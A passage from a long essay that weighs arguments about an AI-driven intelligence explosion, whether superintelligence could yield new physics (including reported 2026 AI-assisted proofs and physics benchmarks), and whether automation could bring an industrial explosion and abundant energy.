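Even if AI systems could do the work of human researchers at almost no cost, they would still need chips to run experiments. Suppose that research input depends equally on labour and computing power, and is proportional to the square root of their product. If labour doubles while computing power stays the same, input rises by only 41%, which is half a doubling on a logarithmic scale. A return of 1.2 for each doubling of input then becomes 0.6 for each doubling of labour, and progress slows down. For progress to accelerate, the original return would have to be above 2.

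Better software can ease this constraint. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that kind. In the example, labour and usable computing power would then both double, and the return would go back to 1.2.

Efficiency gains help a great deal if experiments on small models show what will work on large ones. If researchers instead have to test each idea on a model as large as the best current one, experiments grow along with the models and use up the gains. Genewein and colleagues expect that even purely digital researchers will have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results.

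MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that with so much labour available, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of work on planning the most useful experiments and analysing the data. This would surely help, since human researchers can't plan nearly so carefully. But some questions about a large model may be impossible to answer until someone trains it.

### Three kinds of explosion

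*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: AI can improve AI software, design better chips or produce more chips. A software explosion uses only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion also uses the second, and a full-stack explosion uses all three.

The feedback loops run at different speeds. A company can install better software on the computers it already has, but to use a better chip design, it has to wait for a factory to make the chips. A large increase in chip production isn't possible until new factories are built.

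One kind of intelligence explosion could happen without another. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of research yields 0.7 of a doubling through software, 0.3 through better chips and 0.2 through more chips. The gains multiply, so the doublings add. If AI improves only software, the return is 0.7 and progress slows. If it also improves chips, the return is 1 and progress is steady. Progress accelerates only if AI also expands chip production, which raises the return to 1.2.

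If a software explosion failed to happen, Davidson and colleagues think the other two would remain possible, although they might start more gradually. A software explosion could also happen without the others, reaching the limits of existing chips within a few years while chip factories still took years to build. Someone who predicts "an intelligence explosion" should say which kind, because a full-stack explosion also depends on how quickly machines can take over physical work.

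### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad thinks advocates have assumed fast growth without supporting it. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find once the easy ones have been found. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more labour and money into research.

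The semiconductor figures are weaker evidence against an explosion than they seem. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period, while research increased eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of research therefore brought about five doublings of transistor counts, far above the threshold of 1. Even if progress per researcher falls steeply, overall progress can accelerate as long as it adds research capacity faster than the problems get harder. A commenter on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper makes a similar point, citing work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in which growth becomes hyperbolic despite strong diminishing returns.

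Genewein and colleagues add that AI companies could expand their research staff much faster than the chip industry did. They estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, after about fifteen months a company could run eighteen times as many artificial researchers for the same money. They acknowledge that this calculation covers only the thinking part of research.

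Thorstad separately objects that growth in transistor counts is not the same as growth in intelligence. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The gains look linear partly because of the scales used to measure them, such as Elo ratings in chess.

Companies can also use extra chips to run more copies of an AI instead of a smarter one. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by how many human researchers it would take to make the same contribution, so they don't need a scale of intelligence. Doubling the number of copies wouldn't double progress, because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work.

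Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A step that nobody can speed up limits the whole process, as slow experiments do in biology. If that step takes a tenth of the total time, the process can become at most ten times faster. That would still fit ten years of AI research into one, but it would be a one-time increase in speed. One commenter replies that AI developers can often get around a shortage. If they lack data, they can use computing power to generate more, or design algorithms that need less. Another asks why bottlenecks didn't prevent superhuman play in chess and Go.

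A chess program can improve by playing against itself millions of times because the rules determine who won. Nobody has a comparable test of general ability at superhuman levels. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. If an AI system can't tell which of its changes to a successor helped, the successor may get worse.

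Physical limits will end any explosion eventually, but they don't show that it would end before it mattered. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Software may still have a lot of room to improve, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. In the example with a return of 1.2, AI would become 100,000 times as capable in about six and a half years.

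Thorstad's remaining argument is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He shows, for example, that Bostrom was wrong to attribute the past doubling of computing capacity to roughly constant design effort, since that effort had grown enormously. This argument is strong against anyone who, like Good, is confident that an explosion will follow. It is weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who give even odds and so already allow for a good chance that the return is too low.

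### What the evidence up to 2026 shows

AI systems now do work that would once have taken skilled people much longer. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the best systems matched experts on self-contained machine-learning problems with time limits of up to about four hours. Genewein and colleagues list much larger projects, including one in which AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks, and another in which it found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs.

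Some of this work feeds back into AI. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model guides a search for better programs, found faster ways to multiply matrices, the main calculation in AI models. It also improved circuits for production chips. Models may also be improving their successors by producing training data. A model can use extra computing power to work out a good answer, and its developers can then train the next model to give such answers directly. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman in a similar way, although its basic design stayed the same.

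We can't tell from this whether the return is above 1. If programming takes up a third of a research team's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the team works one and a half times as fast, but the gain happens only once. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most new technologies give researchers a one-time productivity gain like this and can't sustain further progress by themselves.

Fast progress in AI isn't enough evidence of an intelligence explosion either, because much of it comes from spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. A better sign that AI is speeding up its own software development would be algorithmic efficiency growing by a larger factor each year while companies added chips and staff no faster than before. Current estimates of that growth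 range from about threefold to sixfold a year, so a moderate acceleration would be hard to detect.

Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". They think self-improvement might fizzle out quickly or require resources that grow too fast to sustain, and they call for research on predicting from early data where it would level off. For now, the evidence shows that AI contributes to its own development, but it is compatible with a return above or below 1.

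### Could AGI arrive without an explosion?

Human-level AI might not lead to an intelligence explosion, for several reasons. The return on AI improvements might be below 1, meaning that each improvement leads to a smaller one. A shortage of chips might hold back research even with unlimited labour. People might also decide not to let an explosion happen. Chalmers considers motives the most likely obstacle, including those of AI systems that choose not to create successors. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown as a bottleneck, perhaps after accidents or misuse, but they note that competition between countries and companies could override it.

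AGI that stayed at human level would probably not stay rare, because it could become cheap enough to run in enormous numbers. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment in chips stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and a little under a thousand in ten. This projection depends on the trends lasting a decade, which Thorstad's evidence about Moore's law gives some reason to doubt.

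Genewein and colleagues think millions or billions of human-level AI systems, each running much faster than a person, would probably amount to a superintelligence. They require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a problem for ten years. Recursive improvement is only one of their four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The others are running AI on a larger scale, finding new designs for it and organising many AI agents into groups.

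Running more copies of an AI may not help if progress requires a new concept. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern AI model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton. They find it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity, and a million copies trained on the same material might fail at the same point. If today's systems have a similar limit, large numbers of them could transform ordinary research without surpassing the best human scientists at finding new concepts.

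AGI, an intelligence explosion and superintelligence are therefore separate outcomes, although each makes the others more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse's even odds of an accelerating software loop apply only once AI can do the research. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of such AI should put the chance of getting both at about 30%. The chance of eventually getting superintelligence could be considerably higher, because slower progress can also lead to it.

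## Would superintelligence bring new physics?

Even if superintelligence arrives, whether through an intelligence explosion or more slowly, Altman's promise that we will discover "all of physics" could come true in one sense and fail in another, because people use "new physics" for at least four kinds of achievement.

| What people call new physics | Example | What decides whether it has succeeded |
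|---|---|---|
| A harder calculation within a known theory | A more exact formula for how particles scatter | Independent calculations agree |
| A new consistent theory | A quantum theory of gravity without contradictions | Mathematical argument |
| A new confirmed theory | General relativity after 1919 | Observations that rival theories get wrong |
| A technology that needs a new theory | The transistor, which needed quantum mechanics | A working device |

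A superintelligence could do the calculation and find the consistent theory by thought alone, if computing counts as thought. It could not confirm the theory that way, because a consistent theory can still be wrong. Newton's theory of gravity is consistent as far as anyone knows, but it predicts a slightly wrong orbit for Mercury. The technology requires a confirmed theory, and someone also has to build it.

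### Mathematics, where thought is enough

Mathematicians don't need observations in this way. If a proof is correct, its theorem is true, and anyone can check the proof by reasoning alone.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that prompted Musk's post. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every point where the zeta function equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly 1/2. If this is true, the prime numbers lie along the number line about as evenly as they could. Computers had already checked more than ten trillion of these points without finding an exception. A physicist would accept a law on far less evidence, but mathematicians needed a proof because an exception could still have turned up further out.

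Alpöge took his approach from Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's proof depends on a tool from calculus that isn't available for the whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he replaced this tool with a series of transformations, and he credits Claude with calculating how many the proof needed.

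He published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Such a proof could still mislead people if the checking software had a bug, or if the code proved a weaker theorem than the one its author announced. To guard against bugs, members of the Lean community and of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, ran several independently written checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. To make sure the theorem was not a weaker one, the communities compared Alpöge's statement of the hypothesis with the one already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's statement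 twenty months earlier, so he could not have worded it to suit his proof.

On 21 November, the two communities certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks, which found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproved assumptions (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). According to the Russian news report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a few extra checks were still running the next day, but the finished ones had found no errors. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function, but not for wider classes of functions.

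Mathematicians can already use the theorem, but people still have to understand its proof. Alpöge has published no version for human readers, and he concedes that his summary of Claude's steps may make no sense. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medalist, says no human fully understands the argument yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to pay. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president says the rules date from before AI.

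OpenAI had announced a comparable result on 8 September, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Another of the institute's prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, for example by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI said that its AI agents had found such a breakdown, and it released a formal proof. Hindustan Times calls this a "forced" version of the problem, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The institute's official wording allows such a force in a proof of breakdown, although many mathematicians care most about the case without one. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) counts the prize problem as solved, but in November Hindustan Times named the Poincaré conjecture as the only one of the seven prize problems solved so far.

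Even if the institute accepts the result, it won't be new physics. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real water is made of molecules. The equations would stop describing the water long before any part of it reached infinite speed.

### Calculations that AI can already do

Physicists have no equivalent of Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs. Hugging Face's *physics-intern*, which describes an AI agent for physics research, explains that theorists work without experiments, at least at first, and that their subject isn't formal enough for proof software. An AI system therefore has no reliable way to check its work, although someone can check the final answer to many calculations.

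Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues used such calculations to test AI agents. They collected 50 research problems from experts, on subjects from black holes to fluid flow. Nobody had published the answers, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. In one problem, the agent has to calculate the "Page time" of a certain black hole, which is roughly when it starts to release information about what fell in. To do this, the agent has to find a published paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four dimensions and write a program to solve them. The team asked for answers that were numerical, so that a computer could grade them, and hard to guess.

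Reports of the results differ because the experts corrected their answers during the work. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) writes that leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results that Raju presented in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored nearly 90% on the full set. When the team showed Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, its replies identified mistakes in theirs instead, and the experts agreed after checking again. Chandra and colleagues therefore report a final score of 49 out of 50, at an average cost of under $3 a problem. Without web access, Astra solved 46.

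The final score is the one to use, but it may be slightly too high. The corrections were prompted by differences between Astra's answers and the experts', so a mistake that Astra and an expert shared could have gone unnoticed. The team also ran the full test only once. If the 50 problems were a random sample from a large pool, 49 correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to nearly 100%. Still, Andreas Karch, one of the experts who had got an answer wrong, now gives Astra roughly one of his old papers each day, and he says it has comments on nearly all of them.

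No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve. Physicists face a similar task when they look for a law that explains their measurements. But Kagan-Kans calls the problem something of a trick question, so we can't conclude much from the failure.

Other tests have produced lower scores. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to derive published results and to work out what would change if a theory's assumptions were different. The models fully solved 49% to 68% of the derivations. They solved 19% to 74% of the problems on altered theories without outside material. Zhang and colleagues graded the parts of each answer and found conceptual errors and missing arguments that a check of the final number might miss.

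In both tests, a person had already posed the problem. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after physicists have a theory and have found a good question about it. In their experience, AI agents dwell on details that a physicist would find dull, and when a problem proves too hard, they are poor at switching to an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues admit that they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences. Even *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a collection of 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, favours problems for which people can check a proposed solution fairly clearly.

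AI has sometimes come up with the idea for a calculation as well as carrying it out. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) describes how the physicist Andrew Strominger got stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. ChatGPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and a more powerful internal OpenAI model proved it in 12 hours. Strominger and his colleagues then spent a week checking the solution by hand. The result was new, but it followed from an existing theory.

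### Nine loops

Some calculations are out of reach because they seem to need too much computing power. In 4gravitons' *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (2026), the former theoretical physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to solve one of these with the computers an ordinary academic can use. He chose this kind of problem because sceptics often dismiss frightening predictions about AI, such as self-replicating nanobots, by arguing that designing such things would take more computing power than anyone could build. If AI could find a way around one such limit, that argument would be weaker.

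His suggestions included a scattering amplitude, a formula physicists use to calculate how likely each outcome is when particles collide. They build it up in steps called loops, each of which makes the formula more exact and much harder to work out. For six particles in a simplified theory called planar N=4 super-Yang–Mills, Lance Dixon of the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory and his colleagues had gone from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, and von Hippel asked for nine.

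He got them within about a month, according to *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026). Two physicists at Anthropic had given Claude a one-sentence description of the problem, told it to keep going and asked for an update every few hours. Claude used the "bootstrap" method that Dixon and others had developed. Much like solving a sudoku, the method starts with all the functions that could be the answer and uses physical principles to rule them out until only one is left.

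According to IT之家's *Anthropic Claude 刷新物理学世界纪录*, the usual procedure for one route would have involved 1.85 million unknowns, too many for the computer's memory. Claude used one symmetry to guess part of the answer and used others to help cut the number to 76,000. It also did the whole calculation by a second route. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients agreed and that each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000. Dixon spent two weeks checking the result and confirmed it.

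Claude met the challenge, but von Hippel had deliberately chosen problems that researchers could solve with known methods if they had enough computing power. The nine-loop amplitude also comes from a simplified theory that physicists use for practice. No particles in nature obey this theory, so no experiment could test the answer.

### A claimed theory of quantum gravity

The best-known missing theory in physics is a quantum theory of gravity. General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of spacetime, while quantum theories describe all the other forces. If theorists treat gravity as small ripples on a fixed background and apply the usual quantum rules, they get infinite answers. They can remove the infinities only by adding an unlimited number of unknown constants.

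In a preprint dated 25 November 2026, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, Chandrasekaran (2026) proposes a way around this. He considers a region of spacetime between two cones of light rays, one spreading out from an earlier event and the other converging on a later one. General relativity restricts which gravitational fields are possible, and these restrictions are much easier to solve on such cones. Chandrasekaran solves them first and applies quantum rules only to the quantities that remain free. He reports a finite answer for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, the particles that would carry gravity, where the usual expansion gives an infinite one. He also says he recovers the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole and, as an approximation, Einstein's equations.

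Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist with a rival theory, reports in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that Chandrasekaran credits GPT-6 Astra in his preprint's acknowledgements and that Altman shared the preprint. Oppenheim calls Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but thinks the preprint doesn't come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity.

Oppenheim accepts the part of the argument that comes before the quantum rules. But theorists can solve the restrictions in more than one way, and he thinks the choice will almost certainly affect the resulting quantum theory. A theory of gravity must also give the same physics in any coordinates, and he says Chandrasekaran assumes this instead of showing it. The entropy calculation requires a region of spacetime to have a finite number of independent quantum states, and he thinks the proof of this assumes its conclusion. Finally, the derivation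 of Einstein's equations relies on a mathematical object, the Hamiltonian operator, that he says Chandrasekaran never constructs.

Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check the preprint against them. They listed 21 and concluded that Chandrasekaran solves one, avoids seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim hasn't checked every detail, so the tally deserves less weight than his own objections. Chandrasekaran writes that his approach satisfies the axioms he sets out, so other specialists will have to work through the argument. They have no program that could settle the matter in a day, which Lean was able to do for the Riemann hypothesis.

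If all of Oppenheim's objections were wrong, Chandrasekaran would have a consistent theory, but nobody would know whether it was true. Chandrasekaran checks it mainly against results from other theories, and some of these are also untested. For example, nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole. Theory predicts that a black hole as heavy as the Sun glows at about 60 billionths of a degree above absolute zero. The radiation in the space around it has more than 40 million times that temperature and would drown out the glow.

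### Why experiments are the limit

Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915. It predicts that the Sun bends starlight that just grazes it by 1.75 arcseconds, where an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. A calculation based on Newton's theory gives half as much. Astronomers of the time could only see stars so close to the Sun during a total eclipse, so they had to wait until 29 May 1919. Arthur Eddington then photographed the stars from the island of Príncipe, and another British team did so from Sobral in Brazil. Their main results were 1.61 and 1.98 arcseconds. (Another telescope at Sobral gave about 0.9, but the astronomers discounted it because its images were blurred.)

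Einstein had predicted roughly the smaller value in 1911, before he finished the theory. A German expedition set out to measure it during an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia interned its members. Einstein corrected his number by further reasoning, but he could not confirm the new one that way. A superintelligence that worked out general relativity in an afternoon would still have needed eclipse measurements, or some other observation, to know that the theory was true.

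The observations are much harder to make for quantum gravity. The quantum effects of gravity should become strong when particles collide at about 10^19 GeV, the Planck energy. (One GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton.) A single collision would need about as much energy as a car gets from a full tank of petrol. The most powerful accelerator in the world, the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, reaches 13,600 GeV in a ring 27 kilometres round. The Planck energy is about 900 trillion times higher. With the same magnets, the size of a ring grows in proportion to its energy, so reaching the Planck energy would take a ring about 2,500 light years round.

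Better technology would shrink the machine, but not to a practical size. Experimental plasma accelerators have added energy at up to about 100 GeV per metre over short distances, around a thousand times the rate in conventional machines. An accelerator that sustained this rate along its whole length would still be 13 light years long.

Experiments at lower energies could also reveal new laws, but they take time too. CERN's proposed next collider, a ring about 91 kilometres around, would not start running before the 2040s. Altman's example of solving high-energy physics in one year therefore looks plausible only if the decisive measurements already exist or can be made quickly.

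### What better minds could do with less data

The decisive measurements for new physics might already exist. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and later measurements put the difference at 43 arcseconds a century. Many suspected that an unknown planet was the cause. In 1915, Einstein found that general relativity gives the right figure without any adjustable numbers. Strong evidence for the theory had therefore existed for 56 years before anyone had the idea that explained it.

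Today's records are far larger. In 2007, astronomers searching old radio telescope data found a short, powerful burst of radio waves recorded in 2001. It was the first known fast radio burst, and astronomers have since found thousands. A superintelligence that could read every scientific archive might notice many things that people have missed.

Better minds might also think of cheaper experiments. Some ideas about quantum gravity imply that light with more energy travels slightly slower. No laboratory could detect the difference, but over billions of years it would add up. In 2009, the Fermi space telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays from about seven billion light years away, and the most energetic ray arrived less than a second after the burst began. This allowed physicists to rule out the simplest versions of the idea without building a giant accelerator.

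Physicists have also proposed putting two tiny objects into states in which each is in two places at once, and testing whether gravity alone can link those states. If it can, gravity isn't an ordinary classical force, and Oppenheim's theory, which keeps gravity classical, is wrong. The experiment would fit in a laboratory, but the objects would be heavy for a quantum experiment, which makes it extremely difficult to keep them in such a delicate state. The result would not show which quantum theory of gravity is right.

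So physics doesn't always have to wait for giant machines. But more ideas don't always help when data are scarce. In December 2015, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider reported slightly more pairs of photons at one energy than they had expected, a possible sign of a new particle. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain the excess, but only more measurements could show whether it was real. By August 2016, the teams had collected more data and the excess had disappeared.

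Archives are also incomplete. Bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second inside each of the collider's two largest detectors, and computers save the data from only a few thousand of these crossings. The computers select them using rules that physicists wrote with known kinds of events in mind. If the discarded data contained something unexpected, nobody can recover it.

The chance of new physics also depends on facts that intelligence can't change. Most of the matter in the universe is dark matter, which astronomers know only from its gravity. A well-designed detector might catch dark matter particles if they also respond to some other force, but probably not if they respond only to gravity. Suppose there is a 40% chance that some undiscovered law has effects that people could measure within twenty years of superintelligence arriving. Even a perfect physicist would then have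 at most a 40% chance of confirming a new law in that time.

### Technology without new physics

Some technologies do depend on theories that were once new. Engineers needed quantum mechanics to develop the transistor, and because of relativity they must correct the clocks on navigation satellites by about 38 millionths of a second a day. But the effects these technologies rely on occur in ordinary matter and at modest energies. A law that shows up only near the Planck energy would be hard for engineers to use for the same reason that it is hard for physicists to test. Even the Higgs boson, which physicists discovered in 2012 at far lower energies, has no known practical use.

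Many of the inventions people hope for don't need new laws of physics. A material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature would be a major discovery, but it could obey the quantum mechanics physicists already have. Fusion and solar power don't need new fundamental physics either. Physicists worked out the main reactions that power the Sun in the late 1930s, and Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Fusion engineers still struggle to control hot plasma and to find materials that can withstand it, but these are problems within known laws, and more demanding calculations can help with them. Superintelligence could therefore help to make energy abundant without discovering any new laws of nature.

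## Would it bring abundant energy and very fast economic growth?

Fusion plants and solar farms need steel, land, cables and workers, though not new physics. Most of the goods people have in mind when they predict great wealth also need materials, land and workers. Abundant energy and very fast growth therefore both depend on how much AI could speed up physical production, which is a different question from how intelligent it becomes.

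### What would count as abundance?

"Abundant energy" can mean cheap energy, measured by the price per kilowatt-hour, or high energy use, measured per person. People use about 20 terawatts (trillion watts) on average, including fuel for cars and heating. That is about 2.4 kilowatts each, as if everyone on Earth ran an electric kettle day and night. The average American uses roughly four times as much.

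Cheaper electricity and more electricity don't always go together. A government can lower the price through subsidies without generating any more power, and data centres can use far more power while households pay higher prices. Cheap generation doesn't guarantee cheap electricity. If a household pays 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, 6 for generation and 10 for cables, storage and taxes, then free generation would cut its bill by less than 40%.

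World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 23 years. At 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, it would double every 2.6 years and grow almost fourteenfold in a decade. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also require output to be 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so that recovery from a wartime collapse doesn't count.

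### The industrial explosion

A company can use its profits to buy machines but not to manufacture workers, so it has to staff a second factory with people who would otherwise work somewhere else. AI-run robots would remove this limit because factories could produce their own workforce. In an industrial explosion, robots and factories would build more robots and factories at an accelerating pace.

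*The industrial explosion*, an analysis from Forethought, divides the process into three stages.

| Stage | What happens | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People do the physical work and AI tells them how | Output rises about tenfold within a few years |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots do all the physical work, including building robots | The stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year at first |
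| Nanotechnology | Very small machines build things with great precision | Doublings might take days or weeks |

The estimate for the first stage multiplies three guesses. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, better management might triple what firms produce, and the number of manual workers might double as AI takes over office jobs. Together these give a twelvefold increase, which the analysis rounds to tenfold. The first guess relies on studies in which the very best manual workers produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average worker. But some of their advantage probably comes from strength and practice, which an AI can't pass on through instructions.

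For the second stage, the analysis compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers produced value equal to about half that of their buildings and machines, so at that rate they could produce enough to double this capital in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one year. By comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

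Robots would also get cheaper as factories made more of them. Experience across the whole economy suggests that costs halve, and the growth rate doubles, after about three doublings of output. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on, all the doublings would fit into six years. This is hyperbolic growth again, so some limit has to stop it. Forethought looks for one in biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that something with a brain can copy itself that quickly. But flies and rats can only make more of themselves, while an industrial economy also has to make things like computer chips and transformers.

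*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the speed of the second stage using more detailed data, from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder replaces human labour in these tables with robots and chips, then works out how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

A hypothetical economy shows why the answer is so high. It has machines worth 100. Each year, they produce goods worth 80, and machines worth 10 wear out. If people consume four-fifths of the output, as Americans roughly do, they reinvest 16. Of that, 10 replaces worn-out machines, so the stock grows by 6% a year. If people reinvest everything, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. Today, reinvesting everything would be pointless because there would be nobody to operate the extra machines.

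Binder finds that a fully automated American economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes this, because they are a small part of total output. If people consumed half of the output, output would double every 20 months. Forethought's results agree with Binder's, but the two are not fully independent because Binder suggested one of Forethought's methods.

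His calculation assumes AGI but no superintelligence, no new technology and no recursive self-improvement. An industrial explosion could therefore happen even if AI never got much beyond human level. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, also argue that the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger for physical industry than for software.

The step from AGI to capable robots is the least certain part of Binder's argument. He reasons that some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control, so an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a machine. He thinks suitable hardware exists because people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. If a $30,000 robot worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it would earn back its price in six weeks.

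Hardly any companies pay people in poor countries a dollar an hour to operate robots remotely, a point raised in the debate about the 0.4% estimate. If good robot bodies were cheap, some companies should already find this profitable. Binder's claim that remote control was only worthwhile where a person couldn't be present doesn't explain why they don't. Part of the reason may be connection delays and clumsy controls, which wouldn't affect an AI inside the robot. If those problems aren't the full explanation, the robots themselves still need to improve, and the explosion would have to wait for them.

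### AI needs energy first

AI is currently a large new source of electricity demand. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. Their use rose by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by only 3% (International Energy Agency (IEA), *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). Electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% (Jones, 2026, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*).

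In its latest projection, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. It expects the amount used for AI to triple, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

These amounts are still small on a world scale. Data centres used about 55 gigawatts on average in 2025, less than 0.3% of the 20 terawatts that people use across all forms of energy. Their share of the world's electricity is projected to be 3% in 2030. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) mistakenly calls this 3% of "global energy", which would be more than five times as much. If world electricity demand keeps growing by 3% a year, data centres will account for about a tenth of the growth up to 2030.

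The shortages are mostly local. Britain has about 140 proposed data centres that could together require 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's peak demand. Companies can usually build a data centre faster than a grid operator can connect it, so some have looked for their own power supplies. Microsoft plans to buy power from a reactor at Three Mile Island, and Google has ordered electricity from small reactors. These companies can afford these deals. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) shows that five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas.

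Each AI task needs much less energy than it used to, but people run more tasks, and more demanding ones. If the energy per task falls by two-thirds while the number of tasks quadruples, total use still rises by a third.

### Could AI make energy cheap?

The average cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, without AGI. The price of panels has tended to fall by about a fifth each time the total number ever made doubles. At that rate, about three more doublings would halve the price. If batteries also keep getting cheaper, energy could become abundant in much of the world even if AI stopped improving.

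AI could still speed this up by helping chemists find better battery materials and engineers plan where to put new cables. But panels now make up less than half the cost of a typical solar farm. Much of the rest goes on frames, land, labour and a grid connection, so robots that could install panels cheaply might matter more than better panels.

Fusion has a similar problem. Its fuel is plentiful, but fuel is already a small part of the cost of ordinary nuclear power, where most of the money goes into building the plant. A superintelligence that found a working fusion design would make electricity cheap only if the plants were cheap to build.

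Electricity would also be one of the slower parts of an industrial explosion. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double after AGI arrives and two more to double again, because power stations need a lot of capital and the economy already has so many of them. If AGI arrived in 2030, the world would have four times as much electricity by about 2036. That would fit Altman's prediction of abundant energy in the 2030s, but factories and data centres would use much of the power. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors compete for machinery and builders. It could therefore take several years of an industrial explosion before people's electricity bills fell.

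### The heat limit

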